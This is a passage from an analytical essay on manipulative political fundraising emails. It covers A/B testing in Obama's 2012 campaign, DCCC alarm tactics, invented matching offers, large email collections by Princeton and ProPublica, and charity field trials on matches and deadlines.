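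Showalter put the total gain from testing at about $200 million, and called the figure conservative. The campaign raised somewhat over $500 million online by Showalter's count, so testing would have had to increase revenue by about two thirds. That is hard to reconcile with Fallsgraff's remark to Sutton that a test would sometimes give a lift of 5% or 10%, which is $50,000 to $100,000 on an email expected to raise $1 million. In the two tests with public results, the winner beat the average version by 52% and 176%, but speakers naturally show their most dramatic examples. The estimate also depends on what the campaign would have sent without testing, and experienced writers might have chosen something better than the average of 18 drafts.

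Winning tactics also became less effective over time. The staff suspected that yellow highlighting worked only because it was new, so they ran a test over three consecutive emails with eight groups, one for each possible sequence of highlighted and plain emails. Showalter reported that novelty was a factor. Curse words also lost their effect. According to MediaPost, Fallsgraff concluded that there is no formula for the perfect email and that the only guide was to be different. This campaign's staff treated a tactic's decline as a reason to try something else, and did not describe intensifying the old tactic instead.

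They did, however, increase the number of emails.

### The test of sending more

Alter describes a "More Emails Test", which convinced the campaign that sending more fundraising emails raised more money. The campaign sent more than 400. A former Obama and Clinton staffer said on Common Denominator, a podcast about email marketing, that the campaign compared two segments, one of which received more email, and found that the extra revenue outweighed the extra unsubscribes. Goff thought that ignoring the wish not to be annoying may have been the campaign's greatest conceptual breakthrough, and Alter puts its value at more than $100 million.

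Fallsgraff told Bloomberg Businessweek that "the data didn't show any negative consequences to sending more". That is an overstatement, because by the other accounts unsubscribes did rise, although they were few. In one test of unsubscribe notices, 385 of about 2.3 million recipients unsubscribed, or about one in 6,000. At that rate, the campaign would have lost about 6% of its list by sending 400 emails over the whole race. That figure excludes people who stopped reading without unsubscribing. If a campaign chooses the unsubscribe notice that produces the fewest unsubscribes, the unsubscribe rate also becomes a worse measure of how annoyed people are.

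Obama's campaign also had less reason than most to worry about irritating its subscribers. It would end in November, and Alter writes that it assumed people who unsubscribed in irritation would still vote for Obama. It did not consider what later Democratic campaigns might lose.

Fallsgraff saw the results as a kind of consent. He told marketers that "we let our supporters design the program we were running", and that when people complained about the volume, the list's response had shown it was fine. But the list had 16 million names and about 4.5 million people gave, so the complaints may have come largely from people who didn't give and whose silence had no effect on the results. Still, he told NPR (2015) that the campaign never wanted to harass supporters into leaving, and he admitted to Bloomberg Businessweek that even his father had mentioned the number of emails.

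Some readers noticed the change before the staff explained it. The Dish's *Campaign Spam* (2012) quotes a blogger who remembered the 2008 emails for their "data, strategy, and an air of knowingness" and found the 2012 ones "hectoring, manipulative, full of angst". The change may have come from heavier testing, or from money being harder to raise. Showalter recalled that early in the 2012 race the average online donation was half what it had been four years before.

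### "All hope is lost"

The Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee (DCCC), which works to elect Democrats to the House, sent the emails that made the style notorious. TIME collected its subject lines from a single week in May 2014, more than five months before the election. They included "All Hope is Lost", "throw in the towel", "EVISCERATED" and "DEVASTATING defeat". The emails used the despair as a reason to donate. The Washington Times (2014) quotes one warning that if Democrats were "blown out right now" they might as well give up hope until 2016.

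The DCCC was using urgency in its fundraising emails before Obama's staff had published anything. In an October 2012 email collected by ProPublica, it told supporters that it had 24 hours to close a spending gap. Its Senate counterpart promised to match gifts 3-to-1 that same month. In Nextgov's *House Democrats Exploit Their Technological Edge in Fundraising* (2014), the DCCC's digital director, Brandon English, dated the committee's online program to the 2004 or 2006 election cycle and said that many of the things it had worked on came together in 2012.

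Nextgov reports that the committee raised a record $49.3 million online in the whole 2012 cycle and $19.4 million in 2013, twice as much as in 2011. By late May 2014 it had already passed the 2012 record. HuffPost gives a total of over $70 million for 2014, nearly all from email.

The committee's leaders treated this as proof that the emails were right. According to The New Republic, the chairman, Steve Israel, told reporters that he found himself apologizing around the country for the number of emails, "but it works". He cited $5.5 million from 270,000 donations in August, about $20 each. The Daily Beast quotes him describing an "R & D lab" that constantly adjusted the message, the supposed sender and the frequency, and calling the approach a mix of "intuition and market research". The committee's executive director, Kelly Ward, said in a newspaper article archived by News Sniffer that people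 on the email list were truly outraged at the Republican Congress and responded with contributions.

None of this isolates the effect of the style, because the committee was also sending more email and its supporters were angry at a Republican House. The total would probably have risen with calmer emails too, and only a comparison between calm and alarming emails could show by how much. An article in The Hill recalls that the DCCC claimed to have tested its messages with excellent results, but the results themselves would be more useful. An activist who spoke to HuffPost acknowledged that the committee had raised a lot of money, but said nobody knew whether "a more engaging string of emails" would have raised even more.

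Israel also defended the tone as honest, saying that Democrats faced a hard election and that donors respected him for saying so. He had a point about the election, since few people expected Democrats to win the House and Republicans went on to win their largest majority since 1928. But he had also said that candidates must not hear that the sky is falling, because that hurts recruiting and fundraising. When an interviewer asked about the contrast, he answered that some messages motivate people more than others and that telling supporters they could relax would not bring in the resources. That is an argument about what raises money, and it would be the same if the election were going well.

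Critics mainly complained that the committee had measured the wrong thing. The Hill's article argued that the committee "won the wrong game", because its job was to win seats. Others worried about tiring the people on the email list. HuffPost cites M+R figures for 2014 in which nonprofits' fundraising emails got 11% fewer responses while online revenue rose by 14%. Together, these results make sending more email look sensible to each sender, even as readers tire of it.

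The DCCC replied that its list consisted mostly of habitual voters, which doesn't show how the emails affected them. Zac Moffatt, a Republican who had been Mitt Romney's digital director, gave a better reply. He asked why an outsider's gut feeling should count for more than the calculations of people who could see both the donations and the unsubscribes. He may have been right about the committee's own losses, but the committee could not see how its emails affected donations to other groups. *Ossoff DEFEATED! Ossoff VICTORIOUS!*, a post by the marketing-software company Braze, mentions a 2014 study in which people exposed to DCCC emails later gave 15% less to left-leaning groups than people who were not. That would be a serious loss, but the figure is second-hand, and it is weak evidence of the emails' effect unless the recipients were chosen at random.

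### Republicans

Moffatt had worked with a much smaller list. ABC News' *Odd Obama Email Subject Lines Drew Huge Cash* (2012) cites a study by the email-monitoring firm Return Path, which found that Obama had 13 million subscribers, five times as many as Romney. The study also found that 68% of Obama's emails reached the inbox, compared with 50% of Romney's. Tests on a smaller list give noisier results, so if testing were the main cause of the style, Republican emails in those years should have been milder.

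Joe Rospars, the chief digital strategist of both Obama campaigns, thought the opposite. In *Obama Digital Guru to Democrats* (Rospars, 2014), he says Republican fundraising content was no less annoying or disingenuous than the Democrats', and often far worse, and that people complained less only because fewer were on the lists. Rospars wasn't neutral, but if he was right, harsh emails didn't require a testing operation like Obama's. By 2020 list size was no longer much of an obstacle, and Trump's campaign was sending 17 emails a day in October, by Blue State's count.

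### From committees to consulting firms

House and Senate candidates asked their consultants for subject lines like Obama's, and one consultant told Good Morning America that a lot of them looked at Obama and said, "I want what he's having". A campaign that copies a subject line like "Hey" but not the testing that selected it has no way of noticing when the line stops working. Noticing this was one of the main reasons Obama's campaign tested again.

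Staff also took these methods from one campaign to the next. The podcast guest who described the test of sending more email worked for Obama's campaign and Obama's nonprofit, then for Charlie Crist's 2014 race in Florida and Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. Clinton's team did some further testing but mostly sent as much email as possible, on the working assumption that what the Obama campaign had found with its list in 2012 would hold for theirs.

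Former DCCC staff founded Mothership Strategies, the firm whose commissions and client PACs Bonica later traced. The New Republic says the firm's 2017 emails for Jon Ossoff, a House candidate in Georgia, descended from the DCCC's 2014 style. They predicted doom and promised special donation matches, and their subject lines often contradicted emails from earlier the same day. Ossoff raised $23.6 million and lost by nearly four points. In a similarly Republican district in South Carolina, Archie Parnell raised $763,000 and lost by a similar margin.

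The DCCC still used this style around a 2018 special election in Pennsylvania, with subject lines including "Conor Lamb DEFEATED?!" and "Conor Lamb WINS?!", according to BuzzFeed News' *This Is B-A-D*. An operative quoted in the article traced the model to the DCCC of 2013 and called it exhausting for voters. The DCCC's spokesman responded that the committee had raised more than $50 million online so far that cycle.

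Some of the harshest critics of scare tactics had worked for Obama. One of them, Matthew McGregor, told BuzzFeed News that the fundraising of Obama, Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders had shown that Democrats don't need such tactics. But Obama's campaign also did well with alarming emails. In its testing, the subject line "Some scary numbers" came second to "I will be outspent", and TIME lists an email warning "We could lose" among the campaign's most successful.

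Rospars's version is easier to defend. He said that Obama's staff tested relentlessly but applied a "creative filter" to keep the experiments consistent with the kind of organization they wanted to be. If the filter worked as he described, staff rejected some drafts before testing could show whether they raised money. The filter evidently let through a good deal of alarm and at least one fake "Re:", but the emails and subject lines quoted here contain no invented matches or announcements of defeats that had not happened.

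Sanders's staff made the stronger claim that a campaign could do without the style altogether. His 2016 campaign sent emails of 1,000 to 2,000 words and raised $218 million online. Michael Whitney, who managed its digital fundraising, contrasted this with what he called the "brutal math" of short-term returns at the DCCC and Mothership. The Sanders emails also contained some hyperbole, and the campaign once had to correct misleading information about the price of a Clinton fundraiser. Its total is also weak evidence of what the same emails would raise for a House candidate little known outside the district, as Ossoff was before 2017. Nobody has reported testing Sanders's emails against Mothership's on random halves of the same list.

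### Who told these stories, and to whom

Most of the detail about 2012 comes from people who had just won and were speaking to marketers. Sutton's article also announced that Fallsgraff and Showalter would give the keynote at his publication's conference, in a session whose title attributed $500 million to A/B testing. Goff's slides end with his address at a consulting firm. Such speakers have reason to make testing look powerful and the emails look harmless. Fallsgraff told another marketing audience that honesty and authenticity were central to the messages.

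The DCCC's leaders declined to discuss the committee's fundraising playbook with the Center for Public Integrity for *Are congressional Democrats lying their way to riches?* In public, they defended it only by citing donation totals. The two Obama tests are more informative, but their subject lines are forecasts, greetings, deadlines and invitations, and neither test compared a false claim with a true one in otherwise identical emails.

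## What large collections of political emails show

Campaigns keep most of their test results private, but anyone can subscribe to their emails. Researchers and journalists have done so on a large scale, which lets them count how often senders use a tactic, so they don't have to rely on examples that staff or critics picked.

*Manipulative tactics are the norm in political emails* describes the best-known collection, which a Princeton University group assembled. The group's software signed up for mailing lists automatically, and a mail server stored the emails they sent. Over the 2020 election cycle, the group collected more than 300,000 emails from over 3,000 senders, including federal and state candidates and PACs. The Cyber Post, a news site, quotes the researchers as saying that the collection was about a hundred times as large as any that academics had analyzed before.

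### Six ways to get an email opened

The researchers searched sender names and subject lines for six tactics, all of which aim to get the recipient to open the email.

Three of them depend on the wording of the subject line. Some subject lines leave out what the email is about, like "bumping this for you" or "let's prove him wrong", so the reader has to open it to find out. Others are sensational, like "(no!) Mark Kelly SLANDERED!", or urgent, like "1 huge goal, 1 last chance to help reach it!"

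The other three are dark patterns. Some senders obscure their names, using "Megan" for example, so that recipients have to open the email to find out who sent it. Some give their name as "John, me (2)", which is how Gmail shows a conversation the recipient has already joined. Others put "Re:" or "Fwd:" before the subject to pass off a mass email as a reply or a forwarded message, as Obama's campaign did in 2012 with "Re: I will be outspent".

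The median active sender used dark patterns in 5% of its emails and the wording tactics in 37%. News reports still quote different figures from the 2020 working paper version of *Manipulative tactics are the norm in political emails*, which covered only the first 100,000 emails, from December 2019 to June 2020, and counted all six tactics together. In that version, the median sender used at least one tactic in 43% of its emails, and 99% of senders used one at least occasionally. The sum of the two later figures is close to 43% only by coincidence, since medians don't add and one email can use both kinds of tactic.

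The 99% figure sounds worse than it is, because one vague subject line in a whole campaign is enough to count. Readers also can't tell from a subject line alone whether a deadline is real. The Cyber Post lists "April Deadline (via Team Graham)" as an example of urgency, but a reader would need to know what was due in April to judge whether it was honest. The figures therefore measure pressure and teasing much better than they measure deception.

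Large collections of political emails provide some evidence of why campaigns use manipulative tactics. According to MediaPost's *Political Email Campaigns Use 'Devious' Fundraising Tactics, Princeton Study Finds*, the senders in the working paper included 1,084 federal candidates, 1,359 state candidates, 264 PACs and 127 other organizations. Many of the state candidates must have had email lists too small for a useful test of these tactics. If nearly all of them used the tactics anyway, they probably copied them from a consultant's template or from other campaigns' emails.

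The working paper also found that a majority of all emails used a tactic, although the median sender did so in only 43% of its emails. The senders that sent the most emails, and so had the most chances to test, may also have used the tactics most. But the same gap would also appear if a minority of senders, large or small, used them in nearly every email.

The difference between 5% and 37% is harder to explain by testing alone. Adding "Re:" to a subject line takes almost no effort. If it reliably raised more money, a campaign that kept every tactic that won its tests should use it in far more than 5% of emails. Perhaps it works badly, quickly loses its effect, or feels to staff like crossing a line, but the emails alone don't show which.

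### What several addresses can reveal

A researcher who gives each organization a different email address can see which ones pass it on. Alan Michaels's team at Virginia Tech began this way, using each of almost 300 fake identities for a single sign-up. Any unexpected email to one of these identities could only have resulted from that sign-up, according to Virginia Tech's *Researchers investigate how political campaigns use and abuse email addresses* (2025).

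Of the 322 organizations that shared the Princeton group's address, 133 had no privacy policy, and only about a quarter disclosed the sharing in one. An earlier count reported by MediaPost covered 200 senders, 14 of which had said they did not share personal information. *'If Everything Is Urgent, Then Nothing Is'* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that 54% of 4,650 Americans surveyed in 2026 complained of political messages they had never signed up for.

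Researchers can also detect A/B tests by signing up several addresses to the same list. The Princeton group collected emails at different locations in the United States and compared the copies. If one address gets a plain subject line and another gets the same email with a sensational one, the sender is probably testing the sensational version. The group concluded that senders use A/B testing to refine their manipulative tactics.

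When versions of an email differ in a tactic like a fake "Re:", testing is a more plausible explanation than tailoring to places, because a campaign has no obvious reason to send a fake "Re:" to Ohio and not to Oregon. Other differences can come from tailoring. In 2012, for example, Obama's campaign urged supporters in safe states to travel to competitive states nearby.

Even then, the comparison shows only that campaigns tried manipulative variants alongside others. It doesn't show which variant raised more money, by how much, or whether writers copied the winner. In terms of the Price equation, the emails show that drafts vary in manipulativeness, but not whether writers copy the more manipulative ones more often.

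Collections also miss most losing variants, because few people receive them. In Ellen Hart's test, the plain email about television ads went to 50,000 of her million addresses. A researcher with ten addresses on Hart's list would have a 40% chance of getting at least one copy. Most of the time, all ten would receive the email from Megan, and the researcher would have no evidence that Hart had tried another version.

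### ProPublica's Message Machine

Collecting emails from hundreds of real subscribers avoids part of this problem. In March 2012, Dan Sinker and his wife each received an email from Obama's deputy campaign manager. His asked for $20 to help try out a new donation tool, while hers asked for $25 and described a grandmother whose donation had won her a dinner with the president. Sinker and ProPublica then asked other recipients for their copies, and the 190 people who sent them in had received at least six versions. ProPublica could not determine in *Reverse-Engineering Obama's Message Machine* whether the campaign was testing the versions or tailoring them to what it knew about each person.

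ProPublica then asked readers to forward all their campaign email to its Message Machine project. The project eventually collected more than 30,000 emails, which its software sorted into about 2,000 mailings with 4,000 variations. ProPublica's *Explore Hundreds of Campaign Emails in the Message Machine*, written midway through the project, gives an average of two variations per email and a maximum of nine.

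That is far fewer than the 12 to 18 versions that Obama's staff described, but both accounts could be true. The project had about 15 copies of each mailing. If a campaign tests on 20% of its list, only about three of those copies would come from the test groups, so most of the versions would never reach the project. Versions based on very different drafts may also have looked like separate mailings.

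The project used decision trees, a simple machine-learning method, to predict from readers' personal details which version of an email each would get. The clearest pattern was that campaigns asked past donors for more money. Mel Roseman, a retired teacher in Los Angeles, had given to the Democratic Senatorial Campaign Committee (DSCC) twice under different versions of his name. The DSCC's software apparently treated him as two people. One day in August, the committee asked him for $5 and, fifteen minutes later, for $25.

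The method could also find a pattern that wasn't there. ProPublica's *Message Machine Starts Providing Answers* originally reported that Obama's campaign had targeted an email called "Good Morning" by age. Showalter told ProPublica that the campaign had sent the versions to random groups and had almost never targeted fundraising emails by age. ProPublica removed the passage. A dozen copies of an email are rarely enough for an outsider to rule out chance when older people get one version and younger people get another.

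A bigger collection could capture both the losing and winning versions of an email and show which won. The archive records 82 recipients and four variations of one Obama email with the subject line "Deadline:". If 82 of Hart's subscribers had forwarded their mail, the chance of catching her losing version would have been over 98%. The winner would be easy to identify because most people would have it and it would have arrived hours after the test copies. Nobody appears to have identified winners this way. Doing so would show whether manipulative drafts usually win, but not how much more money the winners raised.

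### False claims in the body of the email

The tactics in the Princeton study get people to open an email. Many of the outright false claims are in the body, and nobody has counted them on a similar scale. The Princeton group did note that some emails invite readers to answer a survey, then make it look as though only donors can submit their answers.

Some emails imitate debt collectors. In *Why Are Political Groups Pretending to Be Debt Collectors?* (The Nation, 2015), a former staff member of the progressive blog Firedoglake describes how the tactic began. In January 2010 the writer emailed 250,000 people about a petition on healthcare reform, with the subject line "Final notice". A coworker who received the email panicked, thinking she was about to lose her car. The labor federation AFL-CIO had used "Final Notice—Payment Past Due" the same month, also for a petition. By 2015 the DCCC was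 raising money from a sender address that began "FINAL-NOTICE", and Republican committees had tried the tactic too.

The writer chose "Final notice" because they thought it would get more people to look, not because of a test. Testing may have helped it spread afterward, and the article blames a culture of "optimization" in which staff adopt any change that raises a little more. But its claim that debt scares "probably achieve a decent bump" is a guess.

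A DCCC official defended these emails by saying that readers quickly understand what they are looking at. That is partly true, since the text usually turns into a fundraising pitch within a few sentences, but by then the scare has already caught the reader's attention. Other false claims work only if the donor still believes them when paying. Time (2014) found House Majority PAC, a Democratic group, and the National Republican Senatorial Committee offering ordinary online donors a meaningless "membership". It also found both parties' House committees promising triple matches, which experts called an outright lie. House Majority PAC also pretended that some of its emails came from staff members' "(personal)" accounts or iPads.

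Campaigns were still using invented memberships twelve years later. *Trump email threatens voters’ MAGA status* (Lynch, 2026) reports that an August 2026 email from Trump told readers their "supporter status" had been canceled and that a donation would restore it. Democratic groups have sent similar emails. Bonica's newsletter, data4democracy, quotes one that told the recipient they were "the only Democrat in your city who hasn't responded", and another that claimed to have named the recipient to a Social Security advisory board and showed a Social Security card.

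The DCCC also sent emails saying it was not asking for money. The Center for Public Integrity counted more than two dozen between January 2017 and early 2018, and every one asked for money. One, from Nancy Pelosi, had the subject line "NOT asking you for money" and led to a survey about the Russia investigation that ended by asking for "$3 (or more!)".

### Which party does it more

Which party looks worse depends on the measure. The Center for Public Integrity found that no other national party committee used the "not asking" line so openly, apart from a couple of emails from the Democratic Senatorial Campaign Committee (DSCC). The Democrats look worse by this measure.

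For *Now in your inbox* (Astor, 2021), the New York Times reviewed political emails for false statements about politics and policy. In August 2021 the newspaper subscribed to the lists of 390 members of Congress who were running for reelection, and its reporters read more than 2,500 emails. They found misinformation in about 15% of the Republicans' emails and 2% of the Democrats'. Several Republicans, for example, claimed that Joe Biden would pay every illegal immigrant $450,000. The figure came from talks about settling lawsuits by families whom the Trump administration had separated at the border. Only eight of the 28 emails that used the figure put it in context. Some emails tied the false claim directly to the donation, such as one from Senator John Kennedy with a link labeled "RUSH $500 TO STOP ILLEGAL PAYMENTS!"

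But the newspaper read only emails from sitting members of Congress, so its sample excluded the party committees and PACs, which sent most of the fake memberships and notices described above.

*Biden's Puppet and McConnell's Protege* (Cheek and Allen, 2024), a small study of 291 emails from the 2023 Kentucky governor's race, found the same five manipulative tactics prominent in both parties' campaigns.

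### Have the emails become more manipulative?

If repeated testing produced the style, emails should have become more manipulative as results accumulated. No published study appears to have checked this by counting the same tactics in the same way over several election cycles. The collections that exist each measured something else:

| Emails from | Collected by | Number | What they measured |
|---|---|---|---|
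| 2012 | ProPublica | 30,000 | Differences between versions of an email |
| 2019–2020 | Princeton group | 300,000 | Six tactics in sender names and subject lines |
| 2021 | The New York Times | 2,500 | False or misleading statements |
| 2023 | Cheek and Allen | 291 | Five tactics, including personalization and visual rhetoric |

For 2014 there are only lists of bad examples, such as Time's list and the DCCC subject lines that made the style notorious. Other recent work doesn't fill this gap. *Battle for Inbox and Bucks* (Chen, Borah and colleagues, 2024) compared 4,051 emails from Trump and Biden, all from the 2020 race. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) includes 2,076 emails from a public archive but measures AI-written text, not manipulation. Virginia Tech tracked presidential campaigns' emails from November 2023 to April 2025 and measured how many arrived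 and how often they asked for money.

Many people who know the field believe that the emails have got worse. Astor writes that "the volume, the baldness and the reach of the false claims have increased", but gives no earlier figure for comparison. Frank Luntz, a Republican pollster, told the newspaper that the people behind the emails had "realised the more extreme the claim, the better the response". That is close to the selection argument, except that the people he describes know why they are choosing extreme claims. In the 2026 survey, half of the respondents complained of exaggerated claims or false urgency. No earlier survey asked them the same question, and one of the 2026 survey's two sponsors, Civic Shout, is an advertising platform whose chief executive campaigns against these tactics.

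There is some direct evidence that individual senders escalate their claims. Trump's campaign advertised a growing match in 2020, and Bonica quotes an email warning that Social Security checks would be "SLASHED by $500/month", two days after an email that put the cut at $460. These cases fit the idea that invented numbers are easy to inflate, but critics are also more likely to notice and save them than a match that shrank from one month to the next.

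The scattered examples fit another explanation about as well, that the tactics spread to more senders without any one sender becoming worse. Nearly every device now in use was already there by 2014. Debt notices date from 2010 at the latest, and false replies and matching offers from 2012. Some of the deception is older than mass fundraising by email. In 2004 the College Republicans caused a scandal with letters that asked elderly people to donate to "Republican Headquarters" and admitted only in small print that the group had no tie to the party. Some recent emails are also no more manipulative than older ones. Subject lines from July 2026 that MPR News collected include "Please read before deleting" and "We really need your help", which would not have stood out in 2012.

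The growth in volume alone could also make emails seem less honest than they used to be. Someone who gets three times as many emails will see three times as many fake deadlines, even if the share of dishonest emails hasn't changed.

The 2012 emails included both honest and deceptive ones. On October 17, Obama's campaign sent supporters an email, included in ProPublica's *Message Machine*, with the subject line "Real quick:". It said that "Tonight is the campaign's final FEC deadline" and that 20 days remained in the race. This was accurate, because the last pre-election reporting period closes 20 days before a federal election. The campaign ran 84 A/B tests that day, so at least some of the year's most heavily tested email used a real deadline.

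A proper comparison would need to follow the same senders. The DCCC, the DSCC and the Democratic National Committee would be good candidates because they write to supporters every election cycle, and ProPublica's 2012 archive has 360, 199 and 231 emails from them, respectively. The Princeton group has released its emails and a preliminary version of its code, so a researcher could search for the same six tactics in both sets and in later ones.

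The comparison would have to account for who was subscribed. ProPublica's readers were real supporters, many of whom had given money, while the Princeton emails came to addresses set up to collect them. Campaigns treat donors differently. When researchers at Virginia Tech had some of their fake identities donate to presidential candidates, those identities received about two and a half times as many emails as the others and more requests for money. If the extra emails are also pushier, a collection made with addresses that never donate will understate how pushy the emails to the most generous supporters are.

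## Field experiments on matching offers, urgency and wording

The selection argument holds only if manipulative drafts get more responses than plain ones. Randomized trials can test this condition one tactic at a time, and economists and psychologists have published several, mostly with charities.

The matching offers and deadlines in the main charity trials were real. People who can't tell a real match from an invented one will respond to both alike, so these trials also estimate what a false offer would raise in the first few hours of a campaign's test. They don't show what donors do if they find out the offer was false.

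### Why political matching claims are rarely true

About 13,000 of the first 100,000 emails in the Princeton collection contained a matching claim, according to Nonprofit Quarterly. A charity can honor such a claim by finding one rich donor, but a federal candidate can't, because the law caps what each person may give. The cap was $2,700 per election, or $5,400 for a primary and general election together, when Roll Call published *Unlocking the Truth About Matching Fundraising Emails* (2017). In September 2017, Mikie Sherrill's campaign for a House seat in New Jersey told supporters that one anonymous donor would double everything it raised by midnight Saturday, which it called a "windfall", though the donor could legally have added no more than $5,400.

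Campaigns therefore often refer to a group of donors, as Ellen Hart's did. If her 5X match were real and the email from Megan raised the expected $28,800, the group would owe $144,000. At the 2017 contribution limit for one election, that would take 54 people who had given nothing so far and would give only if Dana and the others did. The next email with a match would require another 54. Sludge's *The Democrats Won't Stop Spamming* (2025) quotes the research group OpenSecrets as saying that even a one-to-one match would need "a coordinated network of wealthy donors".

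With a higher multiple, a matching donor reaches the contribution limit on a smaller gift. Mother Jones' *Trump Campaign Claims It'll Match Donors in Honor of Mike Pence* (2020) describes an 825% match, which would turn a $100 gift into $925. Trump's later committee, Save America, offered a tenfold match when nobody could give it more than $5,000 a year. Talking Points Memo calculated in *Inside Trump Promises To Match Donor Contributions By Eyebrow-Raising Amounts* that a single donor could not have matched any gift above $500. The committee did not answer the site's questions about whether matching donors existed.

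Contribution limits don't explain every doubtful match, since some real matches would have been legal but expensive. House Majority PAC, which promised a 600% match in 2025, is a super PAC and may take unlimited sums from one person. Candidates may also give their own campaigns as much as they like. The Western Journal's *Nancy Pelosi Told Major Lie to Her Own Donors*, a hostile summary of an Axios report, says that Pelosi's campaign sent at least 50 emails in three months promising that she would "personally" match gifts, but records showed no contributions of her own money.

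Fundraisers who talked to reporters mostly defended a weaker claim than the one in their emails. Consultants from both parties conceded to Roll Call that the larger donors would almost surely give anyway. Taryn Rosenkranz, who started the DCCC's online fundraising in 2005 and brought matching from direct mail into its email, said much of the point was to get those donors to give a little earlier. Outsiders can't check a match, because campaigns usually tie it to a sum of money rather than to particular donors, and it doesn't appear in their FEC reports. Even if a campaign can name the large donors, a small gift doesn't bring in any of their money if they would have given regardless.

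Juliana Dolcimascolo of Sapphire Strategies says in Campaigns & Elections' *Are Email Fundraising Practitioners Ready for a Federal Crackdown?* that her firm first finds a large donor who will "well over match" what others give. The election lawyer Dan Backer advises his clients to set up a real matching program, according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *About That Rise in Small Donors*. James Bell, by contrast, ran fake PACs for both Trump and Biden supporters and pleaded guilty to wire fraud in 2021. The Justice Department said that nobody ever matched any of the donations he had promised by email to match fivefold.

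### What a match adds to donations

*Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?* (Karlan and List, 2007) reports the best-known trial of matching offers, run with a liberal American nonprofit that works on civil liberties. In August 2005 the group wrote to 50,083 past donors, leaving out those who had given over $1,000. Everyone got the same four-page letter about Supreme Court nominations, except that a random two thirds were also told that a "concerned fellow member" would match their gift. Their reply cards repeated the offer in bold. The match was randomly set at $1, $2 or $3 for each dollar given. The offer was true, as anonymous supporters had agreed to pay the match only if others gave.

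The share of people who gave within a month rose from 1.8% without a match to 2.2% with one. Revenue rose by 19%, from 81.3 to 96.7 cents per letter. The average gift didn't grow, so the extra revenue came from more people giving. The increase in donors is very unlikely to be due to chance. The increase in revenue is more likely to be, since the 15-cent gap has a standard error of about 8 cents.

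Raising the match rate made no clear difference, although fundraising manuals recommended higher matches. The letters raised an average of 94 cents each with a 1:1 match, $1.03 with 2:1 and 94 cents with 3:1. The trial could still have missed a modest effect, because its standard errors are consistent with a 3:1 match raising up to about 25% more or 25% less than a 1:1 match. A campaign with millions of addresses could detect and exploit a much smaller gain.

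The match alone may not explain all the extra donors either. Its reply card also said "NOW IS THE TIME TO GIVE!" and urged people not to lose the match, while the other card had a large logo in that space, so the trial tested matching together with some urgency. The effect also depended on where people lived. In states that George W. Bush had won in 2004, the match increased revenue by 55%. In states that John Kerry had won, letters raised an average of 90 cents each without a match and 89 cents with one.

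Later trials have been less favorable to matching. *Small matches and charitable giving* (Karlan, List and Shafir, 2011) found only weak evidence that matching worked. Across the whole sample, the match increased giving only after its deadline had passed. Active supporters tended to respond well, but people who had stopped giving either ignored the offer or gave less.

*Encouraging Small Donor Contributions* (Green, Krasno and colleagues, 2015) tested whether reminding New York City voters of a real match would increase political donations. The city adds public money to small contributions to local candidates, and in 2013 it paid $6 for every dollar of a resident's first $175. The researchers picked out voters who were more likely than average to donate and sent a random sample of them one of four messages asking them to give to a candidate of their choice. Half of the messages mentioned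 the match. According to the candidates' financial disclosures, the reminder had no effect. Only a message that mentioned policy, in general terms, increased donations.

This result shows that a real sixfold match isn't enough to make people give. It doesn't show that a match would fail in a candidate's email, because these messages were nonpartisan and had no particular candidate, opponent or deadline. Some of these voters may also have already known about the program. *Small Donor Empowerment Depends on the Details* explains that the city expected matching to work mainly by giving candidates a reason to look for small donors.

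*No Substitute for the Real Thing* (2020) gives another reason for caution. The researchers asked fundraising experts to predict the results of several new ways to present a match. Experts and economic theory both favored crediting donors for the matched money as well as their own, but that version did significantly worse in a trial with a nonprofit's past donors, and again in a second trial. So when a framing wins a campaign's test, the staff may well not have known beforehand that it would.

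No published trial appears to have compared a match as high as 400% with a smaller one. If matches that large work the way the civil liberties group's did, an email promising a 400% match should raise about as much as one promising 100%, and testing would give campaigns little reason to inflate the number, yet they have. Political donors may respond to large multiples even if donors to a civil liberties group don't, or the gain may be too small for academic trials to detect. Campaigns may also raise the number without any gain, since inflating an invented match costs them nothing. In the civil liberties trial, a real 3:1 match brought in $3.75 per letter once the matching donors had paid, so the group had a good reason to want a higher rate, while a campaign that invents the match gets only the extra 15 cents per letter from recipients.

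Who funds a match may matter more than the match ratio. Nonprofit Quarterly describes a trial in which a poverty charity raised more by naming the Gates Foundation as the matching donor than by leaving the donor unnamed. A match may work partly because a respected donor's involvement is evidence that the charity is good, and an unnamed "group of supporters" provides much less of that evidence.

### Deadlines and reminders

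A match usually comes with a deadline. Damgaard and Gravert (2014), in *Now or never! The effect of deadlines on charitable giving*, tested different deadline lengths on about 62,000 past donors to a Danish church charity. For each person who gave in time, the researchers added a small gift from their own funds. Email recipients had 3, 10 or 34 days to give. Text message recipients had either until midnight the next day, or three days, or about a month.

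A shorter deadline did not detectably increase the number of gifts. Most people who gave did so within two or three days, whatever the deadline. The email part of the trial was too small to show much, with only 31 donors in the group with the 3-day deadline and nine in the one with the longest. The text messages brought in 1,281 gifts. Of the people given the two short deadlines, 3.9% gave, compared with 3.5% of those who had a month, a difference that could easily be chance.

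The short deadlines roughly doubled the share of text recipients who unsubscribed, from 1.5% to 3%. Even if the deadlines did increase giving, the charity lost three or four subscribers for each extra gift.

The university's summary, *Longer deadlines make people donate more money* (Aarhus BSS), emphasizes instead that email donors gave larger amounts when they had longer to give. The average gift for the longest deadline comes from nine donors, so it is weak evidence. In a trial by Knowles, Servátka and colleagues (2021), people could earn a donation for charity by completing a survey. More of them did so with no deadline than with a deadline of a week or a month. The survey required time instead of money, but adding a deadline again didn't help.

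All these deadlines were real, and all but the midnight one gave donors more time than political emails usually do. Nobody appears to have published a trial that compares an email with a real midnight deadline to the same email with an invented deadline or none. The Danish charity left the deadline out of its subject line, so its trial couldn't show whether urgency makes people more likely to open an email.

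The Danish researchers also tested a reminder by sending one group with a 10-day deadline a second email three days before it expired. That group had 46 donors, compared with 30 in the group without one. But its members were also 75% more likely to unsubscribe, so about 140 additional people unsubscribed for 16 additional donors. A six-hour test of revenue would favor the reminder because it wouldn't count the unsubscribes.

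In *The hidden costs of nudging*, a later study with the same charity, Damgaard and Gravert (2018) modeled how much the lost subscribers would have given. *The Hidden Costs of Reminders*, in Behavioral Scientist, estimated that counting these lost future donations reduced the solicitation's total gains by a third. Barack Obama's campaign had tested whether to send more email and concluded that the extra money outweighed the unsubscribes. Both conclusions can be right, because the campaign would end in November and had less need for later donations.

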